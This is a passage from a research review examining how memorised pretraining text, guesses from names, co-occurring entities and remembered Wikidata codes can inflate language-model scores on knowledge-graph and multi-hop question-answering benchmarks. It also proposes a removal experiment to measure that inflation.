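Closed-book results also vary considerably between runs. WebQSP and CWQ are widely used sets of questions with answers in the Freebase knowledge graph, and CWQ's questions are more complex. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly, answered 21.4 percent of WebQSP and 16.6 percent of CWQ. Qwen3-235B, with more than 30 times as many parameters, did only slightly better, at 24.0 and 20.2 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to query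 the graph reached 82.8 and 65.3 percent. Based on these figures, memory could account for at most a modest part of the best systems' scores.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtained very different figures in *Human Cognition Inspired RAG with Knowledge Graph for Complex Problem Solving*. In their closed-book run, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 percent on WebQSP and 24.1 percent on CWQ. LLaMA2-13B scored 47.9 percent on WebQSP, and putting facts from a knowledge graph into its prompt raised that only to 49.3. The best graph-based system they tested reached 57.4. This run suggests that memory could account for most of the score.

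Cheng and colleagues used WebQSP's training questions, while the other team used the official test set. Cheng and colleagues also required an exact match with the reference answer, whereas the other team had a language model judge whether the two answers meant the same thing. Exact match is normally stricter, so the grading does not obviously explain why Cheng and colleagues' scores are higher. Adding the graph may have produced only a small gain because Cheng and colleagues retrieved facts from Wikidata, while WebQSP's reference answers come from Freebase and some may have no match in Wikidata.

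Because models commonly train on Wikidata, Cheng and colleagues added questions about specialised graphs covering shopping, books, academic papers and medicine. LLaMA2-13B's closed-book score on these questions was between 3.1 and 6.8 percent. Either less exposure or harder questions would produce such a drop, and this comparison does not show which one did.

Closed-book scores on WebQSP and HotpotQA cannot isolate the effect of having seen the source. WebQSP has been public since 2016 and HotpotQA since 2018, so a model may have seen the questions as well as the facts, and either could raise its score.

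### Comparing models with different cutoffs

If exposure matters, a model trained on more recent text should do better on recent facts. Lin and colleagues used this idea to motivate HybridRAG-Bench, their benchmark built from new scientific papers. Without supplying any documents, they asked three Qwen models questions about films and sports from CRAG, a benchmark whose questions date from March 2024. The table gives the training cutoffs they list and the percentage of correct answers.

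| Model | Cutoff | Film | Sports | Film, fast-changing facts | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 27.4 |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, both models with 2023 cutoffs answered *Dune* (2021), while Qwen3-32B correctly answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). Accuracy on the sports questions doubled between the oldest and newest models, but their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, rose by only 6.7 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that general improvement is too small to explain the gain in accuracy and that exposure in pretraining can dominate a benchmark score.

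The two percentages are not comparable because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change how often one model beats another, but it would shrink the 6.7 percent to less than 4. The meaningful figure is the 84-point difference. On the usual scale, people should prefer the newer model's answer about 62 percent of the time, which is a considerable improvement.

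Lin and colleagues also cite the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on several tests. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.4 points higher than Qwen2-72B on the leaderboard, a relative gain of about 10 percent. On the film questions, its accuracy was 9.9 points higher, a relative gain of 40 percent. The gain on the film questions was about twice as large in points and four times as large in relative terms.

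The cutoff dates only partly fit the explanation. About half of the total rise on film questions comes between the first two models, which both have cutoffs in 2023, before CRAG's questions existed. Four more months of text may have helped a little. Qwen2.5 may also have trained on more text about older films, or become better at answering such questions. More text about older films would still be source exposure, but the cutoff date would not reveal it.

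Accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts should depend most on the cutoff. In sports, it rose as expected, by 7.8 points between the first two models and by 15.8 points when the cutoff moved into 2024. In film, the larger rise came first, with 10.2 points followed by 6.7. Accuracy on fast-changing film facts also rose less overall than accuracy on all film questions, by 16.9 points compared with 19.4. The relative gains of 315 and 622 percent that Lin and colleagues report for fast-changing facts are large mainly because the oldest model scored close to zero.

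Qwen3-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as the other two models, so size does not explain its lead. However, it can reason step by step before answering, which Gekhman and colleagues found improves its factual recall. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the cutoff only if step-by-step reasoning was turned off. Lin and colleagues' sports results are good evidence that newer text helps with recent facts, but the table as a whole does not show how large the effect is.

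### Sorting questions by what the training text contained

A better design compares different questions on the same model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for models with public training data in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They used a program to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each training document. For every test question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

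The models were more accurate on questions with more such documents. On TriviaQA, accuracy for BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 percent for questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55 percent for those with about 10,000. The count is a rough measure of exposure, because when Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

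Questions about obscure facts might simply be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered questions from a similar benchmark, Natural Questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the relevant text in front of them. Their accuracy shows that the obscure questions were easy to look up, but not that they were as easy as other questions to answer by inference or a sensible guess.

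*CLADE* brings the comparison closer to a single source. It covers 1,800 facts about drugs from PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph. Qwen2.5-7B was right about 65.7 percent of the facts whose answer appears in the drug's Wikipedia article and 32.0 percent of those on which the article is silent, a gap of almost 34 points. Part of the gap arises because the two groups contain different kinds of fact:

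| Kind of fact | Article names the answer | Article is silent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease the drug treats | 84.2 | 44.0 | 40.2 |
| Condition that rules the drug out | 32.5 | 23.4 | 9.1 |
| Off-label use | 57.1 | 31.6 | 25.5 |

Facts about the disease a drug treats are the easiest of the three kinds, and they make up half of the facts found in Wikipedia but only 29 percent of those missing from it. Giving the three kinds equal weight reduces the gap to about 25 points. Some of the remaining gap must come from prominence, because Wikipedia's editors are more likely to mention a drug's best-known uses, which also appear in leaflets, textbooks and news reports. The comparison therefore cannot show what would happen if only the Wikipedia article were missing.

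### When the model has the right passage

All the comparisons by exposure so far test what a model can answer from memory. For a benchmark that supplies documents, the relevant comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar facts, with the right passage supplied for both. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) makes this comparison using nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining corpus is public.

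The researchers searched the 97 million documents in the corpus for answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents, looked for the reference answer in them, and had a language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. By this test, the corpus contained answers to 70.9 percent of the questions. They then gave the models the original SQuAD passage for every question, whether or not the corpus contained its answer.

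By exact match, the best 2.2-billion-parameter model scored 72.1 percent on supported questions and 61.0 percent on unsupported ones. When a language model graded the same answers, the scores were 77.9 and 73.7 percent. Across the five larger models, the gap was 10 to 13 points by exact match but only 4 to 6 points with the more flexible language-model grader.

The way Gu and colleagues sorted the questions may explain much of the difference. They counted a question as supported only if its reference answer appeared word for word in a document. Long or oddly phrased answers are less likely to appear that way, and a model is also less likely to reproduce them exactly. Supported questions would therefore score higher on exact match even if memory made no difference, so the smaller gap is the better estimate. That gap could still partly reflect difficulty, because facts that appear widely on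 the web may also come with clearer passages.

Kandpal and colleagues found the opposite when they gave another family of models, GPT-Neo, the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer to each question. Accuracy fell as the number of relevant training documents rose. They suggest that rarer facts tend to come with simpler questions. The two results can both be right. Kandpal and colleagues compared facts that were more or less common in the training text and dropped any for which they found no document, whereas Gu and colleagues compared facts they found with facts they did not. Memory may help a little in both cases, but for GPT-Neo the easier questions about rare facts may have a larger effect. If differences in difficulty can reverse the result, though, they can also produce a gap of 4 to 6 points.

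### Changing the training data

Experiments that vary a model's training text can avoid this problem, because they compare scores on the same questions with and without exposure. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, includes an early experiment of this kind. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues pretrained the same model on several corpora, then trained and tested it on a range of tasks. On MultiRC, a reading test that takes many of its passages from fiction, replacing general web text with Wikipedia and a collection of books raised exact match from about 26 to 51 percent. On ReCoRD, a reading test based on news, a corpus of news articles raised the score from about 68 to 74 percent.

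The model could read the passages during both tests, so a matching source can evidently help with reading as well as recall. But whole corpora differ in many ways, and a model that has read thousands of novels may be better at following dialogue and long scenes even if it remembers no particular story. That benefit comes from familiarity with a type of text and would carry over to new novels.

Further training on a source the model has already read tells us little about whether seeing the source raises scores. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 34.7 to 31.3 percent on TriviaQA and from 26.0 to 25.3 percent on HotpotQA after further pretraining on Wikipedia text. The paper's explanation is that the model had already memorised much of Wikipedia and had little left to gain. That can be only part of the reason, since the model still got about two-thirds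 of the TriviaQA questions wrong. Models do not always remember what they have read. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of a sample of Wikipedia entities.

Kandpal and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed documents. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, and grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained. They took 100 questions from each group, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The difference was small for questions that had few, because the original model had not done well on them either.

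This was strong evidence that the documents caused the correct answers, but it does not isolate the effect of source exposure, for two reasons. First, the deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, so part of its decline could come from less training overall. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those too. Second, a web page with a TriviaQA question and its answer also mentions both the subject and the answer, so deleting all pages that mention both removes leaked test questions along with ordinary source text.

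### Removing facts with a control for lost text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) largely solved both problems in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. To find out whether a model that learns a fact in English can use it in Persian, they took a 572-million-parameter model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They made several versions of that text with different sentences removed.

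The test covered 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, Oji and colleagues put each of five possible answers into a Persian sentence and counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They put the test together in early 2026, and a native speaker wrote the Persian sentences. The web text came from a collection that already existed, so leaked test questions cannot explain the results.

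| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Accuracy, similar wrong options | Accuracy, random wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without randomly chosen sentences | 7.8% | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| No Persian training | all | 26.0 | 31.4 |

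The second row is the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Oji and colleagues removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or answer in the test, and accuracy hardly changed. When they instead removed all mentions of the subjects, accuracy was 14.8 points below the control with similar wrong options and 19.0 points below it with random ones. The drop therefore came from losing the facts rather than from having less text.

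Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer lowered the score by 7.2 points, about half as much. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also learns facts from the wider document. For example, one sentence may introduce Einstein and a later one may say only that "he" died in Princeton. If so, an experiment that deletes only sentences naming both would underestimate the effect of exposure.

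Persian accuracy fell most for facts that the model also knew in English, from 61.6 percent in the control to 39.9 percent when the subjects were missing. For facts it got wrong in English, Persian accuracy fell from 30.1 to 24.4 percent. The groups differ slightly from model to model, but the pattern agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that removal matters most for well-covered facts.

The 15-point effect comes from a single small model and could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Many of the facts removed from the Persian training text remained in the English text, so they were not completely unfamiliar to the model. Larger models retain more, which would tend to increase the effect of exposure. The most important limitation for benchmarks is that the model had no document to read. The experiment did not test whether a supplied document, such as one stating where Einstein died, would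 make up for most of what the model failed to learn or only some of it.

### The experiment that would settle the size

To measure inflation on a benchmark that supplies documents, researchers would have to remove facts from pretraining and then give the model those facts at test time. None of the removal experiments above did both.

A good version of this experiment would start with a fixed training corpus and new, private questions, to exclude item leakage. The researchers would randomly divide the subjects into two halves, A and B. For multi-hop questions, all the entities in a chain would have to be in the same half; otherwise a model's training text could cover only some of the links. The researchers would then train two models from scratch, model 1 without text about the subjects in A and model 2 without text about those in B. Passages that mention subjects from both halves would have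 to be removed from both corpora.

Each model would answer all the questions. If S₁A is model 1's score on half A, and so on, the effect of exposure is

E = ½ [(S₁B − S₁A) + (S₂A − S₂B)]

Each bracket is one model's score on the facts it saw minus its score on those it did not. Suppose that model 1, which saw B, scores 60 on B and 50 on A, while model 2, which saw A, scores 58 on A and 56 on B. The differences are 10 and 2, which average to an effect of 6 points. Using model 1 alone would give 10, because half B is easier by 4 points. Averaging cancels that advantage, along with any general difference in ability between the models.

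The researchers would run the test three ways: closed-book, with the right document supplied, and with a collection of documents to search. If exposure had a large effect on closed-book scores but almost none when the right document was supplied, it would not be a serious problem for reading tests. An effect of 4 to 6 points with the document supplied would confirm the gap that Gu and colleagues found. The effect could be larger when the model has to search, because a model that has memorized a bridge entity can search for it directly.

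The main obstacle is that famous subjects appear in so many documents that removing them would badly damage the training corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues' loss of 30 percent of C4 suggests. Oji and colleagues avoided this by choosing subjects common enough for the model to learn about but not so common that removing them would distort the training text. The same choice here would make the experiment feasible, but it would probably understate the effect for the well-known people and places that fill many benchmarks. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because GPT-5's closed-book score on MuSiQue was almost double GPT-4o-mini's, and a result from a small model could be far off for the models people compare.

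## What helps the model answer: remembered facts, linked names or identifiers

GPT-5 answered a quarter of the MuSiQue questions without any documents, but a correct answer does not show what the model remembered. To answer "Of which country was the composer of the *Faust Symphony* a citizen?", a model could recall that Liszt wrote the symphony, recall his citizenship and combine the two facts. It could also have learned only that "Faust Symphony" and "Hungary" tend to appear on the same pages. If the task is to write a database query, the model could remember Liszt's code, Q41309, instead of searching for it.

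Whether the model reasoned depends on what it used from memory. A model that recalls two facts and chains them has reasoned, even if it ignored the document it was given, but one that only followed an association between two names has not. A model that remembers an entry's identifier has skipped finding the right entry, but it may still have worked out the rest of the query.

### How often a fact appears

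Models recall a fact better when it appears in more training documents, as Kandpal and colleagues found by counting them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, add the size of the model. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A program checked whether each reference was real and its details correct, and a language model judged whether it fitted the topic. To the results from 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted the curve

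quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives a score of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. Making the model ten times larger raises the score as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more common. A large model may therefore be able to answer questions about obscure subjects from memory even when a small model can't.

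The references that models got right fit this account. Those from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model got more of the less-cited works right. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, gave nine references on political science, eight of them to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

The curve accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in quality, but Smith and colleagues point out that their study is correlational. They had no access to the training data, so *S* only approximates how much text on a topic each model was trained on. The models also selected which references to give, probably those they could recall most accurately. In a benchmark, the builder picks the fact, so these scores may overestimate recall on a typical benchmark question.

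A model's ability to answer from memory depends more on how well known the subject is than on how common the relation is. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B fell steadily from popular to obscure entities but differed little between common and rare relations, probably because facts with rare relations are often about famous subjects. Choosing unusual relations therefore does little to prevent recall if the questions are still about famous subjects such as Einstein.

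### Facts that a bare question does not bring out

A model can also have stored a fact that it fails to produce in a closed-book run. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to just before the answer and having it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two in the usual direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

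The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. A page's popularity affected recall much more than it affected storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed.

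The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how the two were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. This does not explain why recall was so much lower for the rare facts, since the same rules applied to both groups.

If a benchmark supplies a Wikipedia article with the question, the article may work like the passages in this experiment and prompt the model to recall a fact that the question alone did not. A closed-book run would then underestimate how much the model can answer from memory during the real test. Evaluators could check for this by supplying the document with the answer removed. The model could not then read the answer in the document, though it might still infer it from the remaining text instead of remembering it.

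When the reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Each question needed only one fact, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helped the models find it. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on recall agree with this explanation.

The question format also affects how much a model recalls. On open questions, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts in the usual direction and 74 percent in reverse, but in multiple-choice versions the reverse questions were no harder for most models. An evaluator who estimates recall with open questions and then runs a multiple-choice benchmark will again miss some of what the model remembers.

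The number of answers a grader requires can affect scores even more. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes 1,094 questions about little-known facts, graded to separate complete answers from partial ones. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer on only 2.19 to 2.65 percent of the questions. But complete answers were much rarer, and the best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave them only 52.38 percent of the time. A benchmark that accepts any one correct item would make such a model appear to know nearly all the answers.

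### Guesses from the form of a name

A model can answer some questions correctly by guessing from a name, without remembering the fact. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, concluded that the fill-in-the-blank test LAMA could not distinguish recall of facts from good guesses based on names.

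They removed the questions that were easy to guess in two steps. First they deleted every question whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. Then they filtered the questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death. For each part of a person's name, they had BERT complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses for any part, they deleted the question. The filtering removed more than half of the questions about nationality, which is the Wikidata relation in the Liszt example.

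| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | E-BERT without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Answer not in the subject's name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Guessable personal names also removed | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The figures are percentages of correct first guesses, averaged over relations. The last column is a control, a version of the smaller model in which Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a list of numbers representing the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia's text and links. This version had no access to the names' spelling, and its score hardly changed when they removed the guessable questions. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder in general, and BERT did worse on them because it could no longer use the names as clues.

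This is an old result about small models, and today's models have learned far more about real people. But they may still infer the answer from the name when a person is obscure, and benchmarks still ask for nationalities. BERT also may not have guessed the answer to every deleted question, because it could have both learned about Jean Marais and associated his name with French.

Name guesses complicate estimates of source exposure because they raise the closed-book score of a model that never saw the source. When Petroni and colleagues reworded the questions in LAMA, an ELMo model that had not trained on Wikipedia ranked the correct answers almost as high as BERT did. ELMo may have encountered the same facts in other training text or guessed from the names.

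### Names that appear together

On multi-hop questions, a model can also take a shortcut by associating a name in the question with the answer. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to work out that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention her and the United States together, so a model could name the right country without working out the year or the host.

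SOCRATES, a dataset from 2024, tries to exclude this co-occurrence shortcut. Its builders were interested in whether models can chain facts latently, that is, without writing down the intermediate step. In their notation, a question combines two triples that share a bridge entity:

(e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), so that r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

In the example, e₁ is Scarlett Johansson, r₁ is "year of birth", e₂ is 1984, r₂ is "host country of the Summer Olympics in" and e₃ is the United States. The expression on the right applies the first relation to Johansson, then the second to the result.

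The builders took facts from Wikidata and joined those that shared a bridge entity, which gave them about 100,000 cases. They could not see the training data of most models, so they used 4.8 billion public documents as a stand-in. They dropped any question whose e₁ and e₃ appeared together in one of those documents. They also removed cases where a model might guess the answer from how common it is. This left 7,232 cases, about 7 percent of the original number. The Johansson question illustrates the problem well, but the filter would very likely remove it.

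By the builders' standards, 85 percent of the questions in an earlier two-hop dataset allowed shortcuts. Models did not necessarily use them, because a model can see two names on the same page without learning a useful link between them. But a high score on that dataset could not establish that a model had chained facts.

SOCRATES also requires the model to know the two facts. For each case, the evaluator asks for the birth year and the host country separately, and counts the chained question only if both answers are right. The measure is

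composability = (chained answers correct, with both facts known) / (cases with both facts known)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 1,000 chained questions correctly. It knows both facts in 400 cases and gets the chained answer right in 60 of those. Its raw accuracy is 9 percent, but its composability is 15 percent (60 of 400). The other 30 correct answers don't count toward composability, because the model didn't know at least one of the two facts and must have reached the answer some other way.

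This test therefore works only if the model has seen the source facts. If it had never seen Johansson's birth year, we couldn't tell from a wrong answer whether it can chain facts. The builders need the model to have seen each fact but not the two ends of the chain together, which is a much narrower condition than "the model has not seen Wikidata".

The best models of 2024 had a composability of about 80 percent when the bridge entity was a country but only 5 to 6 percent when it was a year. An average over the whole dataset would therefore depend mostly on how many questions of each type the builders included. Claims about how well these models chain facts are meaningful only if they specify the type of bridge entity.

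The difference could have several causes. A person's name often hints at their country but not their birth year, so the first step may be easier when the bridge is a country. Ordinary text also often uses a country to identify something else, as in "the French president", but rarely uses a year that way. The filter could also be less effective for one type than the other, because the stand-in corpus is not the models' actual training data and a search for exact names can miss nicknames or other spellings.

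A drawback of the filter is that it mostly leaves questions about less prominent subjects, because famous people appear on the same page as almost everything else. A model may chain facts about well-known people more easily, and popular benchmarks include many of them.

### Later tests without written reasoning

The models in the SOCRATES study are now two years old, and newer ones do better on similar questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) avoided shortcuts by joining unrelated facts. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few pages would mention both Tesla and radon, and any that did would be unlikely to link them.

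Greenblatt also chose templates with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The models had to give the final answer immediately. In some runs he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more tokens to process but no extra information.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with counting | Three hops | Three hops, with counting |
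|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions correctly. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress has not been steady.

Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini figures, because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. To prevent it, Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and counted a response as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the result at a bit under 10 percent.

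These scores are not directly comparable with SOCRATES results, because Greenblatt reports raw accuracy rather than composability. He checked that Opus 4.5 knew the single facts, and it got 99.7 percent of them right. But an older model may have missed chained answers because it did not know one of the facts, such as who was Miss America in a given year. If GPT-4 knew 70 percent of the facts for each hop, independently, it would know both facts in 49 percent of cases, and its 9.7 percent accuracy would correspond to a composability of about 20 percent.

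Even so, Greenblatt's results are strong evidence that recent models can chain remembered facts without a co-occurrence shortcut or written reasoning. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8 percent of the questions correctly. Most benchmarks allow written reasoning, so a current model that remembers every fact in a chain will usually reach the answer, even if it ignores the documents in a reading test.

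### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Invented facts rule out a shortcut because no web page mentions them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, trained on such facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to chain two invented facts but could chain an invented fact with a real one. Something about facts from ordinary pretraining made them easier to combine.

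Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible explanation. They trained a small model from scratch on triples made of arbitrary symbols. The model saw every single fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step chains during training. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on new chains:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|
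| Also seen in chains | Also seen in chains | Perfect accuracy in the end |
| Seen only by itself | Also seen in chains | Clear improvement late in training |
| Also seen in chains | Seen only by itself | Near chance |
| Seen only by itself | Seen only by itself | Near chance |

Although the model had learned all the facts, its success at chaining two of them depended on whether it had already used the second fact as the second step of some chain. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the order of the model's eight layers. The model had identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. For facts that had appeared only by themselves, the lower layers had always done the lookup, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into output. When the researchers used the same weights for the lower and upper layers, the model could chain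 these facts as well.

If large models work in the same way, exposure to a source gives them both facts and practice in using those facts. Text that uses a fact in passing, as in "the French president", trains the model to use that fact as a later step. A high multi-hop score on familiar subjects could then come from actually chaining facts and still overstate how well the model would chain unfamiliar ones. This is only a hypothesis about large models, because the evidence comes from a tiny model and artificial data.

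Small models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that requires combining one of each. Guessing gives 33.3 percent. The models in the main experiments had up to 8 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens. Only the largest Transformers (the usual design for language models) beat guessing, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. By contrast, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the necessary facts, and it chained two or three of them perfectly when the prompt repeated the question and the tables. A weak model may therefore fail a multi-hop benchmark for reasons unrelated to what it has seen.

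### Identifiers remembered as text

A benchmark that asks for database queries or repairs to faulty triples often requires identifiers, which a model may remember as strings of characters. A model cannot work out Liszt's Wikidata code, Q41309, from his name, so a correct code from a model with no search tool is good evidence of memory.

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four models the name of an entry and asked for its code. They used 30,000 entries from Wikidata and three specialised collections: the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, Uberon, which covers anatomy, and ICD-10, the World Health Organization's list of diseases. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct codes.

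| Model | ICD-10 | Gene Ontology | Uberon | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.48 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.87 | 6.11 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 37.49 | 12.70 | 1.29 | 0.73 |

Wikidata is by far the best known of the four outside medicine and biology, yet GPT-4 knew fewer than one in a hundred of its codes. Bombieri and colleagues' explanation is that doctors and insurers write ICD-10 codes next to the names of diseases, while people who write about Liszt have no reason to mention his Wikidata code, Q41309. Web searches for each name together with its code confirmed that such pairs are much less common for Wikidata than for ICD-10 or the Gene Ontology. ICD-10 may also leave a model less to remember because it gives related diseases neighbouring codes.

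To test the explanation, the researchers sorted the Gene Ontology and ICD-10 entries into 50 groups by how many web pages contained both the name and the code. GPT-4's accuracy rose with this count, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10 (1 would mean that the two orders were identical). GPT-4 made no mistakes in some of the Gene Ontology groups with the highest counts. These correlations are between group averages, so they do not show that web counts predict individual answers equally well. The researchers left Wikidata out of this analysis because the models got so few codes right, so its low score fits the explanation but does not test it.

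How developers prepare Wikidata for training should matter too. The Liszt line in Common Corpus uses names instead of codes, so a model trained on it could learn Liszt's citizenship without learning Q41309 or P27. A closed-book question in plain English tests only knowledge of the facts, so it can't show whether the model has also learned the identifiers.

When GPT-4 gave wrong Wikidata codes, about 15 percent of them did not exist. The rest were real codes for something else, so a query that used one would run normally but return facts about the wrong thing. An evaluator who sees the wrong result may conclude that the model reasoned badly, even if the code was its only mistake.

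Bombieri and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had really memorised a code. They asked the same question several times at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) or in different languages, and calculated

stability = 1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

where *U* is the number of different answers and *M* the number of attempts. Three different answers in 11 attempts give a stability of 0.8. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, stability across temperatures had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy. Repeating the identical question at temperature zero was useless, since a model then tends to repeat its wrong answers as well.

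All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models trained on more text probably know more codes. The study also tested codes for things, not relations. Wikidata has far fewer relations than things, and a relation code like P27 appears in example queries on many subjects, so models may know relation codes much better.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Changing the Johansson question to ask about the *Winter* Olympics in the year she was born can distinguish chaining from linked names. The correct answer becomes Yugoslavia, because Sarajevo hosted the 1984 Winter Games. A model that chains the facts should change its answer, while one that relies on the link between Johansson and the United States will probably still answer "the United States". Evaluators would need many such pairs of questions, and would have to confirm that the model can name both hosts, since it could also fail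 because it can't recall where the 1984 Winter Games were held.

They can also work out how many correct answers chaining could explain. Let *p* be the share of questions for which a model knows both facts, and *c* its composability on questions without shortcuts. If the model chains equally well on the benchmark, chaining explains a share *pc* of its answers. If a shortcut or guess succeeds on a share *s* of the remaining questions, the closed-book score is

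A = pc + (1 − pc)s

Suppose a model knows both facts for 64 percent of the questions, has a composability (*c*) of 30 percent and scores 35 percent. Chaining then explains correct answers to about 19 percent of the questions, and *s* is just under 20 percent. The estimate depends on an accurate value for *c*, which ranged from 5 to 80 percent in SOCRATES depending on the type of bridge. Evaluators would have to measure *c* on questions with the same types of bridge as the benchmark, and under the same reasoning setting.

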